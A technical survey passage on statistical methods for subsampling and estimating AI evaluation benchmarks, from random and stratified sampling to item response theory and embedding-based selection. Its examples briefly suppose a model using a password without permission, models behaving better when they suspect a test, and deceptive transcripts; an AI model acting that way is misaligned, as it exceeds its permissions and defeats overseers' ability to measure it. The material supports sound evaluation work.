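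*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can either estimate a model's average score or find its failures. It predicts scores on untested inputs from other models' results or from similar inputs. To estimate the average, it picks the input that would most reduce its uncertainty. To find failures, it picks inputs with a high predicted chance of failure or a very uncertain prediction. It needed 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to estimate a score to within 1 percent, but that error is larger than most of the failure rates discussed here.

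A search that finds nothing can be evidence if the evaluator knows how often the search succeeds. In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. If the campaign would instead break acceptable models 85 percent of the time, five failed campaigns reduce the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

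To estimate the 90 percent, the evaluator has to run the campaign on a model known to have the problem. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it includes, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. If the target model behaves better when it suspects a test and the known unsafe model does not, the calculation overstates the evidence.

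After a search has found a failure, the evaluator can often estimate how common it is by measuring how often the situation that triggers it arises and how often the model fails in that situation. Suppose a model sometimes uses a password without permission when its task is going badly and the password is in view. The evaluator writes 246 new scenarios of that kind, without selecting the ones that fail, and finds a failure rate of 20 percent, give or take 5 points. In usage logs, the situation arises in one conversation out of 50,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 250,000 conversations, or about four a day at a million conversations a day. Random sampling would take about 750,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. The estimate covers only failures in this situation, so the model's total rate could be higher.

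## Cutting a suite by random sampling

An evaluator who has 1,000 cases but can run only 100 has to choose which ones. The simplest method is to pick them at random, giving every case the same chance. This *simple random sample* is the baseline for judging every other way of cutting a suite.

A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the full-suite score. With a suite of 1,000 cases, each case appears in a tenth of all possible samples of 100, so the average score across those samples equals the full-suite score. The evaluator can also calculate the likely error from the sample itself. Both properties hold even if the new model is unlike any earlier one. The first 100 cases in the file would have neither property, because the suite may be ordered by topic or difficulty.

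### The finite-population correction

When the sample is a large share of the suite, its score is closer to the full-suite score than the ordinary formula implies. With N cases in the suite and n in the sample, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − n/N)

The second factor is the *finite-population correction*. It is about 0.95 when the sample is a tenth of the suite and 0.71 when it is half, and it reaches zero when the evaluator runs everything. It applies only if the target is the full-suite score. Here are the margins of error for a suite of 1,000 unrelated cases and a pass rate of 80 percent:

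| Cases run | Margin for the full-suite score | Margin for all similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 points | 7.8 points |
| 250 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 900 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.5 |

The last column combines the error from cutting the suite with the error from the suite itself being a limited sample, by adding their squares and taking the square root. With 500 cases, each error is 2.5 points and the total is 3.5. Cutting the suite in half therefore widens the margin of error for behaviour beyond the suite only from 2.5 to 3.5 points.

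The finite population correction is valid only when the target is the model's score on the full suite. Someone who runs 900 of 1,000 deception scenarios misuses it if they claim to know the model's general deception rate to within 0.8 points. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* notes that omitting the correction when the suite is the target makes the intervals too wide. The correction applies only to error from the choice of cases, so Qiu's variance formula does not apply it to run-to-run noise.

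To plan a cut, the evaluator divides the number of cases given by the ordinary formula, n₀, by 1 + n₀/N, where N is the number of cases in the full suite. A margin of 5 points at an 80 percent pass rate normally requires 246 cases, but only 165 when estimating the score on a 500-case suite. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) provides a guarantee that doesn't rely on a bell curve or a guessed pass rate. It calculates that 5,000 random MMLU questions, 35.6 percent of the suite, give any model's full score to within 1.54 points with 95 percent confidence. For the same sample, the ordinary formula with the correction gives a margin of at most 1.1 points.

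An evaluator who draws individual cases and wants only the full-suite score does not need a design effect to account for related cases. Drawing whole groups of related cases can reduce precision, and the design effect underestimated that loss in Qiu's ten-template samples. A formula with finite-population terms predicted it almost exactly (a factor of 3.49, against 3.52 measured on other problems).

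### A bad draw affects every model

Evaluators usually draw one subset and use it for every model. If that subset happens to be easy, it inflates all their scores. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) show in *Random Is Almost Enough?* that testing more models doesn't average this error away, because models tend to pass and fail the same cases. Suppose 20 models each pass 80 percent of a 1,000-case suite, and the correlation between any two models' results is 0.5. On a random subset of 100 cases, the error in the models' average score has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, compared with 0.8 if their results were uncorrelated.

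A shared shift does less harm to comparisons between models, since it largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's. It matters more when a score has to meet a fixed threshold, such as a maximum failure rate.

In the BestRand method, the evaluator first runs a few cheap "probe" models on a random pool of cases several times larger than the planned subset. The evaluator then draws many random subsets of the pool and keeps the one on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. If the probes explain half of the variation in difficulty between cases, a perfect match would remove half of the variance of the shared shift. After this selection, cases no longer have exactly equal chances of inclusion, so the simple error formula becomes an approximation.

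### Stratified sampling

*Stratified sampling* prevents some bad draws by dividing the suite into groups, or *strata*, and sampling at random within each. With *proportional allocation*, the evaluator takes the same fraction of every group.

Suppose a suite has two equally large groups, and a model passes 95 percent of one and 45 percent of the other. Its overall pass rate is 70 percent. A simple random sample of 100 cases from a large suite has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or about 4.6 points. Part of that error arises because the share of each group varies between samples. One sample might contain 58 cases from the easier group and another only 43. Taking exactly 50 from each group removes that part and leaves only the variance within the groups. That variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in one group and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 in the other, for an average of 0.1475. The standard error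 is therefore √(0.1475/100), or about 3.8 points. A simple random sample would need about 142 cases to match that.

The benefit of stratification depends on how much pass rates differ between groups. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024). Grouping images by the predicted chance of a correct answer usually worked better than grouping them by appearance. On one dataset, stratification needed about a tenth as many labelled images as simple random sampling, and on another it needed just as many. With large groups, proportional allocation is never less precise than simple random sampling, so choosing groups poorly wastes effort but does little harm to the estimate's precision.

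After drawing a sample, an evaluator can still weight each group's score by that group's share of the full suite, which is called *post-stratification*. Qiu did this with samples of 40 SWE-bench tasks, grouped by difficulty. The weighted scores had a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, compared with roughly 7 to 9 points for plain averages.

### Choosing how many cases each group gets

In the example, results vary much more in the hard group, with its 45 percent pass rate, than in the easy group, with 95 percent, so the hard group should get more of the cases. *Neyman allocation* makes each group's share of the sample proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. The standard deviation is 0.497 for the hard group and 0.218 for the easy one, so the hard group gets about 70 cases and the easy one about 30. This lowers the standard error from 3.8 to 3.6 points.

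The evaluator must now average the two groups' pass rates, each with a weight of one half, to get 70 percent. Counting passes across the whole sample would give 60 percent, because it contains too many hard cases.

Neyman allocation requires knowing the standard deviations before the test. If the evaluator gets them backwards and takes 70 easy cases and 30 hard ones, the standard error rises to 4.7 points, slightly worse than without groups. Fogliato and colleagues saw this happen when they estimated the standard deviations from a model's uncalibrated confidence. (Predictions are *calibrated* if, for example, cases given a 70 percent chance of success succeed about 70 percent of the time.) *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that proportional allocation gives the best guarantee when nothing is known about the variances. The evaluator can also estimate the variances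 during the test. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that draws each case from the group where it seems likely to reduce the error most, while still exploring groups with uncertain variances.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the variances by having a weaker model answer every question ten times. The method groups questions by how much those answers disagree, then samples more heavily from groups where the disagreement suggests a larger variance. Across four benchmarks, it needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labelled answers than simple random sampling for the same precision. On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, 22 labelled answers gave the same precision as 30 under simple random sampling. The saving is worthwhile when experts have to grade the answers, but much less so when a program can, because the weaker model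 still has to answer the whole suite ten times.

### Oversampling small groups

An evaluator may want extra cases from a small group because that group matters in its own right. In the earlier suite of 990 single-agent and ten multi-agent scenarios, a simple random sample of 100 has a 35 percent chance of missing all ten multi-agent scenarios, and proportional allocation would include only one. The evaluator can instead keep all ten and draw 90 of the others at random. Weighting the multi-agent average by 0.01 and the single-agent average by 0.99 still gives an unbiased estimate of the full-suite score, with a standard error of about 3.0 points, the same as for a simple random sample.

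*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) takes this much further with a test set for detecting money laundering. It keeps all the illicit transactions and all the legitimate ones that are hard to classify, and samples only from the easy legitimate ones. In one dataset, 2,139 sampled transactions represent about 1,014,000, so each counts roughly 475 times. The main detector tested raised no false alarms on the easy transactions, and its results on the reduced set exactly matched those on the full set.

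Sampling might work less well for another detector. One false alarm on a sampled transaction would count as about 475 in the full set, and a detector with no false alarms in the sample could still have up to about 1,400 there, by the rule of three.

### Unequal chances and inverse weights

The inverse weights that importance sampling uses for rare failures also work when cutting a fixed suite. If case i has probability πᵢ of being in the sample and a result zᵢ, the estimated score is:

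(1/N) × Σ zᵢ/πᵢ

The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* divides each sampled case's score by that case's chance of selection and adds up the results, so a case with a 1-in-20 chance counts as 20 cases. The sum is an unbiased estimate of the full suite's total score as long as every case has some chance of selection.

*Active testing* updates the chances as results come in. In the method of Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, a second model, called the *surrogate*, predicts where the tested model is likely to make mistakes, and the evaluator draws the next case with probabilities that favour those places. Simply averaging the results would make the model look worse than it is, so each result gets a weight:

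v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

Here M is the planned number of draws, m is the index of the current draw, and q is the probability of picking this case on that draw. If all remaining cases are equally likely to be picked, every weight is 1 and the method reduces to simple random sampling.

The danger comes from cases that the surrogate wrongly rates as safe. Suppose an evaluator will run 100 of 1,000 cases. On the first draw, a case with ten times the average chance of selection has a weight of about 0.19, while a case with a hundredth of the average chance has a weight of about 90. If the second case is drawn and the model fails it, that failure adds about 90 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Usually the case won't be drawn, and the estimate will be slightly too low.

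A simple check is the rough effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 99 weights of 1 and one of 90, it is about 4. Mixing in uniform sampling prevents such large weights here too. If each draw divides half of the selection probability equally among the remaining cases, no weight can exceed 2.

Active testing originally required retraining the surrogate repeatedly, which took too much computation for large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that, on classification tasks, a small surrogate that stays fixed throughout the test was enough to beat standard sampling. When Liu and colleagues adapted the method to models that write out full answers, neither of two versions beat simple random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this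 to large weights on cases where the surrogate was confident and the tested model was not. Their own method avoids this problem by giving all cases in a group the same weight, so a single misjudged case can't get an enormous weight.

Giving test cases unequal chances of selection is more clearly useful for finding failures than for estimating accuracy. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven sampling designs on DistilBERT, a small language model that classified reviews as positive or negative. On 50,000 film reviews, simple random sampling was among the best designs for estimating accuracy and found about 22 failures in 200 tests. A design that favoured reviews the model classified with low confidence found about 79.

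### Prediction-corrected estimates

Results from earlier models can also improve the estimate after a simple random draw. In this method, the *source models* have already run on the full suite, and the *target model* is the new one. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of cases and run the target model on them.
2. Use the sampled cases to fit a formula that predicts the target's result on a case from the source models' results on the same case.
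3. Predict the target's result on every case in the suite, and average the predictions.
4. On the sampled cases, subtract the average prediction from the target's actual score, and add the difference to the average from step 3.

Suppose the predictions average 81 percent over the full suite and 78 percent on the 100 sampled cases, but the target passes 74 percent of the sample. The predictions were 4 points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the full suite is 81 − 4 = 77 percent. The sample is 3 points harder than the suite according to the predictions, so adding 3 points to the observed 74 percent gives the same estimate.

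Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced it to benchmark compression as *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), using a formula that reduces to the same calculation. For an average score, it is also the same as *prediction-powered inference*, a newer family of methods that combines many predictions with a few measured results.

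The only sampling error left is in the correction. If r is the correlation between predicted and actual results, a well-fitted formula reduces the variance to 1 − r² of what a simple random sample of the same size would give. At r = 0.6, that is 0.64, so 100 cases give the same precision as a simple random sample of 100/0.64, or about 156. The equivalent sample is about 110 cases at r = 0.3 and about 278 at r = 0.8.

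These figures assume that the sample is a small part of the suite. At r = 0.6, the 100 cases are worth about 148 if the suite has 1,000 cases, and 122 if it has 200. The predictions help only with cases the target hasn't run, and a smaller suite has fewer of those.

### Why a bad predictor costs little

A predictor that is 20 points too optimistic on every case doesn't change the estimate, because step 4 subtracts the 20 points. If the predictor gives the same number for every case, the estimate is the plain sample average. If the target model differs greatly from all the source models, the predictions are less useful, but they don't bias the estimate towards an older model's score, because the estimate still rests on the target's own results.

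Predictions that vary a lot without matching the results make the estimate worse, because they add noise to the correction. Fogliato and colleagues found that uncalibrated predictions sometimes gave much worse estimates than a plain average, while calibrated ones never did worse. One remedy is to multiply the predictions by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how well they match the sampled results. A factor of 0 gives the plain average.

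A predictor can be right on average and still be of little use. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), a language model predicted people's answers to survey questions. On questions about anchoring (the tendency to stick close to a number one has just seen), it got the population average about right, but its predictions for individual people carried almost no information. The best factor to multiply the predictions by was about 0.01, so they saved practically nothing.

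Overfitting is a risk with small samples. If the evaluator fits a formula with dozens of source models to 50 results, the formula will match those 50 too closely, and the calculated error will be too small. The usual solution is *cross-fitting*, where the evaluator splits the sample into parts and predicts each part with a formula fitted on the others.

### Automated judges with human checks

The same calculation works when an automated judge supplies the prediction and a person supplies the result. Suppose a judge model reads 2,000 transcripts and flags 12 percent as deceptive. People then read a random 200 of them and find deception in 9 percent, while the judge had flagged 13 percent of the same 200. The corrected rate is 12 + (9 − 13) = 8 percent. If the judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.6 with the human ones, the 200 human labels can give an estimate about as precise as nearly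 300 would without the judge. Ling and colleagues point out in their survey that methods like this often save human review but not model runs, since the judge needs a transcript of every case.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, based on the judge's two error rates. Applied to failures, it is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

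*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable transcripts that it does not flag. If the judge flags 3 percent of all transcripts, catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable transcripts, the true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5 percent. If it wrongly flags 2 percent of acceptable transcripts instead, the true failure rate is about 1.3 percent. When failures are rare, the evaluator therefore has to know the false-alarm rate precisely.

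Evaluators can reuse those error rates for the next model without new human labels, but only if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models' transcripts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that judges can be more reliable on some parts of an evaluation than on others. A fresh random sample of human labels for each model costs more but doesn't depend on the judge's error rates staying the same.

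## Choosing representative cases from content and past results

An evaluator who has read the cases, or has results from earlier models, can use that knowledge to choose a subset, hoping to match the accuracy of a random sample with fewer cases. This gives up the guarantee that comes with random sampling, because the estimate is good only if the new model behaves as the selection method assumes.

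Every such method combines a rule for choosing which cases to keep with a formula for estimating the full suite's result from the results on those cases. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) treat the two separately in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, so an evaluator can choose cases with one method's rule and make the estimate with another's formula.

Here is an invented response matrix with six source models and eight cases, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure:

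| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 62.5% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |

The target is model G, and the evaluator can run it on only three cases. So that we can check the estimates, suppose G would pass cases 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 on the full suite, for a score of 62.5 percent.

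### Anchor Points

If models that pass one case nearly always pass another, running both is mostly a waste. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, found many such pairs in six language-classification datasets and built a method on them:

1. For every pair of cases, measure how differently the source models did on them.
2. Choose a few cases, the *anchors*, so that the total distance from every case to its nearest anchor is as small as possible.
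3. Run the target model on the anchors.
4. Average the results, weighting each anchor by the number of cases in its cluster.

In the matrix, we can measure the distance between two cases by counting the source models that passed one and failed the other. Cases 4 and 5 are at distance 0, and cases 1 and 2 are at distance 1 because of model E. With three anchors, the smallest possible total distance is 3, and cases 2, 4 and 7 achieve it. Case 2 represents cases 1 to 3, case 4 represents cases 4 to 6, and case 7 represents cases 7 and 8. (Case 5 would do as well as case 4, and case 8 as well as case 7.)

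G passes cases 2 and 7 and fails case 4, so its estimated score is (3 + 0 + 2)/8, or 62.5 percent. An unweighted average would give 66.7 percent. The weighted estimate equals G's actual score, but partly by luck. The clusters imply that G fails case 5 and passes case 8, but it actually passes case 5 and fails case 8, so the two errors cancel.

Vivek and colleagues used the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, which is more detailed than a pass or failure. They defined the distance between two cases as one minus their correlation. Two cases can correlate strongly even if one is much harder, so the researchers intended the weighted average only for ranking models. To estimate actual results, they fitted a line that predicts each remaining case from its anchor.

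The method needs source models that have run the whole suite, though ten were enough in most of these experiments. It assumes that if the source models pass or fail certain cases together, the target model will too. This assumption can fail when the source models are too alike. Patterns from the BERT family, an older type of language model, transferred badly to other families, and Vivek and colleagues recommend using source models from several families. A model specialised in one subject can also break the pattern. Adding more anchors doesn't necessarily help. The rankings stopped improving as the number of anchors approached 100, and large sets of anchors sometimes did worse than random cases.

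### Item response theory

*Item response theory* (IRT) comes from human exams. It describes each case by its difficulty and its *discrimination*, which is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models, and it describes each model by its ability. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ passes a case with difficulty b and discrimination a is:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

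A model whose ability equals a test case's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing it. If the model's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent when the case's discrimination, a, is 1 and 88 percent when a is 2.

Fitting software looks for the values that best explain the whole response matrix. Six models are far too few for a real fit, but suppose one gave these values:

| Cases | Difficulty (b) | Discrimination (a) |
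|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 |

Two models passed each of cases 4 and 7, so the cases are equally difficult. Case 7 has lower discrimination because C passed it while B, a stronger model, failed it.

To estimate G's ability, the evaluator keeps these values fixed and finds the θ that makes G's results most likely. G passed cases 2 and 7 and failed case 4, which gives a θ of about 0.72.

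*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates. With the values above, a model that passes cases 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model that passes cases 1, 3, 7 and 8 both score 50 percent, but their abilities are 0.66 and −0.10. The first model's estimate is higher because its passes include cases with higher discrimination. In a safety suite, some failures therefore count for more than others, and the weights depend on how earlier models behaved, not on how much harm each failure would do.

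### tinyBenchmarks and metabench

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses IRT for both decisions. It first adapts Anchor Points to passes and failures, then replaces each case's raw results with its IRT values. With hundreds of source models, each case has hundreds of raw results, which makes clustering unreliable. Each case has at most 16 IRT values. There can be more than two because this version of IRT gives each model several abilities and each case a weight for each ability. The evaluator keeps the case nearest the centre of each cluster and weights it by the cluster's size, as before.

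The simplest estimate, called p-IRT, combines the target's actual results on the kept cases with its predicted chances of passing the others. At an ability of 0.72, G has a 90 percent chance of passing each of cases 1 and 3, 36 percent for case 5, 22 percent for case 6 and 43 percent for case 8. These chances add up to about 2.8 expected passes. Adding the two observed passes gives 4.8 out of 8, or 60 percent.

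The prediction for case 8 shows a weakness of using a single ability for each model. Each of the six source models had the same result on case 8 as on case 7. G passed case 7, but the formula still gives it less than an even chance of passing case 8, because the formula can use that pass only as evidence about G's general ability. A formula with two abilities per model could represent whatever cases 7 and 8 have in common.

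Because the IRT predictions may be biased, Maia Polo and colleagues combine them with the weighted average of the actual results, in an estimate called gp-IRT:

estimate = λ × (weighted average) + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT)

For randomly chosen cases, λ = B²/(V/n + B²), where V is the variance of results across cases, n is the number of cases run, and B is the estimated bias of the predictions. B is estimated by fitting the IRT values on some source models and testing the predictions on others. If V is 0.2 and B is 2 percentage points, λ rises from 0.17 with 100 cases to 0.67 with 1,000, so the estimate depends less on IRT as the evaluator runs more cases.

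Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, had results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks with 28,632 cases in total. They proceeded in five steps:

1. Remove cases that more than 95 percent of models pass, cases whose results hardly vary, and cases whose results are almost unrelated to the overall score.
2. Draw 10,000 random subsets of each benchmark and keep the one that best predicts the full score of models set aside for checking. They settled on 350 cases per benchmark for this step.
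3. Fit IRT values to those cases.
4. Divide the range of abilities into bands with equal numbers of models, and keep the most informative case in each band.
5. Estimate a model's ability from the kept cases, and convert it to a score with a smooth curve fitted to the source models.

This left 739 cases. The benchmarks overlap in what they test, so Kipnis and colleagues also predicted each score from all six abilities at once, which reduced the typical error from about 1.9 to 1.5 percentage points. The final version of *Metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and Buschoff, 2025) reports an error of 1.24 points.

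"Most informative" in step 4 refers to *Fisher information*, which measures how much a result narrows down the ability estimate:

I = a² × P(pass) × (1 − P(pass))

A case is most informative for models with about an even chance of passing it, and doubling its discrimination quadruples its peak information. Suppose the matrix has three bands, centred on abilities of −1, 0 and 1. Case 2 is the most informative in the first band, case 4 is the best remaining case in the second, and case 5 is the best remaining case in the third.

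That selection includes two cases with identical results and leaves out both case 7 and case 8. IRT assumes *local independence*: once a model's ability is known, its result on one case doesn't help predict its result on another. A near-copy of a case therefore counts as new evidence. Suites with many paraphrases violate this assumption badly, so evaluators should group the paraphrases before fitting. A case that tests a separate skill can also look like a poor measure of the general ability, so the selection drops it. Fitting several abilities would help, but Kipnis and colleagues avoided this because it requires many more source models per case.

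### Item response theory with few or unusual models

Human exams usually have many candidates and relatively few questions, while AI benchmarks tend to have many questions and relatively few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much this matters by simulating response matrices based on six widely used benchmarks and comparing four methods of fitting item response models under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and unreliable values for individual cases when there were few source models, or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Abilities would not follow a bell curve if, for example, the source models were several versions of one weak model and several versions of one strong model, with little in between.

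The invented matrix shows how the fit can fail when there are few models. Models A and B have the two highest scores and are the only ones that passed case 4. If the fit puts their abilities above all the other models', a steeper curve for case 4 always fits the results better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Evaluators can prevent this by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) makes this assumption for a benchmark with only 24 models, where each case's difficulty and discrimination are estimated from 24 passes or failures. The paper says that this makes the fit much more stable but doesn't fully solve the problem. With 24 models, even a case's pass rate can have a standard error of 10 percentage points, and discrimination is harder to estimate than a pass rate.

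Item response theory (IRT) can work on safety questions when enough models have already answered them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applies it to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, using answers from 192 models, and predicts performance from 1 to 3 percent of the questions. But a developer with a private suite of long agent scenarios may have results from only five or ten models. With so few, clustering the raw results or drawing a random sample is safer than using IRT, which requires estimating two or more values for every scenario.

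### Selection as a regression problem

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao do without abilities altogether. They treat the results on the kept cases as inputs to a regression that predicts the full score. Good inputs are closely related to the full score but not to each other, and a standard method for finding them is *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR). It starts with the case most closely related to the full score. At each later step, it adds the case with the highest value of:

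I(case, full score) ÷ average of I(case, each case already kept)

Here I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The numerator is the case's relevance, and the denominator is its redundancy.

Estimating mutual information takes more than six models, so for the invented matrix we can use the squared correlation as a rough substitute. Case 2 has the highest relevance, at 0.73, so it comes first. For the second step, the candidates are:

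| Candidate | Relevance | Redundancy with case 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 4 or 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| Case 7 or 8 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Case 6 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| Case 1 or 3 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.7 |

mRMR adds case 4 to the subset. Case 5 duplicates case 4, so its average redundancy rises to 0.63 and its ratio falls to 1.0. Case 7 has almost nothing in common with case 4, so its ratio rises to 2.7 and it is selected third. Unlike selection by Fisher information, mRMR penalises the duplicate directly.

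The result is the same three cases that Anchor Points selected, but on real suites the two methods choose differently. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustering picks a subset with about the same spread of difficulty as the full suite, while mRMR mostly picks cases of medium difficulty.

The second decision is how to predict the score. *Ridge regression* gives each kept case a weight, and chooses the weights that minimise:

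sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The penalty λ keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, which is a particular risk when there are more kept cases than source models. In practice the evaluator chooses λ by testing predictions on source models left out of the fit. With λ = 1/3, which gives round numbers here, the formula for the matrix is:

predicted passes = 1.33 + 2.00 × (case 2) + 2.125 × (case 4) + 1.375 × (case 7)

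For G, that comes to 4.71 passes out of 8, or 59 percent.

Ridge regression assumes that each pass adds a fixed amount, whatever happens on the other cases. But passing cases 4 and 7 together might say more about a model than the two passes separately. *Kernel ridge regression* allows for this by comparing the target with each source model. For two models with results x and x′ on the kept cases, the similarity is:

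k(x, x′) = (x · x′ + 1)²

When each result is a pass or a failure, x · x′ is the number of kept cases that both models passed. Squaring accounts for every pair of cases without listing the pairs. If K is the table of similarities between source models and y is the list of their full scores, the source models' weights are α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where I is now the identity matrix. The prediction is the sum of each source model's weight times its similarity to the target. With the same λ, the prediction for G is 4.82 passes, or 60 percent.

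The formulas so far give estimates between 59 and 62.5 percent from the same three results, and one invented model can't show which formula is best. On real benchmarks with pass/fail scores, Bowyer and colleagues got their best predictions from mRMR with the squared kernel when they had 30 or 50 source models. With very few source models, this method predicted poorly and gp-IRT had smaller errors. For most scores with partial credit, ordinary ridge regression was better than the squared kernel.

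The regression pulls predictions towards the middle. In the example, a model that passes all three kept cases gets a predicted score of 85 percent, and one that fails all three gets 17 percent. A new model that could pass the whole suite would therefore get a predicted score about 15 points too low. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. They consider the method best suited to checking a model during training, or comparing variants of models similar to the sources. They found that the prediction-corrected random sample worked better for stronger models.

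### Selection from content alone

A new suite has no response matrix, and running 20 models on every case to build one could cost more than cutting the suite would ever save. The evaluator can instead select cases by their content.

Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, use a language model to turn each case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The text includes the prompt and, depending on the benchmark, the correct answer, the tests that a program must pass or the tools available to the model. They then look for the subset S that maximises the *facility location* function:

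f(S) = sum over all cases i of the highest similarity between i and any case in S

Facility location is named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer is near one. The calculation is almost the same as in Anchor Points, which minimises the total distance from each case to its nearest anchor, but facility location measures similarity by the text and Anchor Points uses past results.

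The function is *submodular*, meaning that a case adds less the more cases the subset already contains. For such functions, adding the best remaining case at each step reaches at least 63 percent of the highest possible total. This guarantee covers only similarity, not the accuracy of the estimated scores.

Suppose that in the invented suite, cases 1, 4 and 7 are about refunds, cases 2, 5 and 8 are about travel bookings, and cases 3 and 6 are about passwords. Two cases have a similarity of 0.8 if they are on the same topic and 0.1 if they are not. The refund and booking cases tie for first choice, each with a total of 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.1. If ties go to the lowest number, case 1 is chosen. Adding another refund case would then raise the total by only 0.2, while adding case 2, about bookings, raises it by 2.3, so case 2 is chosen next. Case 3, about passwords, then adds 1.6.

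The subset covers every topic, but all its cases are easy. G passes all three, so its estimated score is 100 percent, even when topics are weighted by size. The three cases are as varied as possible in content, but the source models' results on them were nearly the same. Cases 4 and 5 had identical results, although they are about different topics.

The same thing happens in real benchmarks. For each question in six MMLU subjects, Vivek and colleagues found its nearest neighbours, the ten other questions on which models behaved most similarly. High-school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other two subjects, but their questions were often not among each other's nearest neighbours. A neighbour of a college chemistry question was as likely to be about clinical knowledge as about college chemistry. In their main experiments, subsets chosen with a general-purpose text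 embedding ranked models worse on average than random subsets.

Yao and colleagues got much better results from embeddings. On 35 benchmarks with more than 61,000 prompts, their method preserved scores better than twelve alternatives. Several of the alternatives concentrated their choices in a single benchmark, and IRT values fitted to only 18 models were unstable. Embeddings probably worked better here than for Vivek and colleagues, who selected within one dataset at a time, because cases within a dataset look alike, while coding, mathematics, tool use and the other areas in this suite are easy to tell apart by their text. So text embeddings are good for spreading a subset across a varied suite but may not help much within one narrow type of test.

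Yao and colleagues' method also relies slightly on past results. They used the results of 12 models to decide how many of each case's closest neighbours to count as similar to it. If every case counted as somewhat similar to every other, one central case would seem to cover nearly everything, and later choices would make little difference.

Another option is to group cases by what they require of a model. Ling and colleagues describe methods that use the skills or reasoning each case requires. In an alignment suite, the labels could include what tempts the model to misbehave, who is applying pressure and whether anyone is watching. Such labels could group the bank and hospital versions of the same fraud dilemma, which text similarity might separate. They could also separate two bank scenarios that differ only in whether the model believes it is being monitored, a difference of a few words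 that might completely change its behaviour.

Content-based selection assumes that cases with similar text or labels produce similar results. It doesn't assume that the target model resembles earlier models, so it is a reasonable choice for an unusual model as well as for a new suite. It fails when behaviour depends on something the text or labels don't capture, such as difficulty in the example above.

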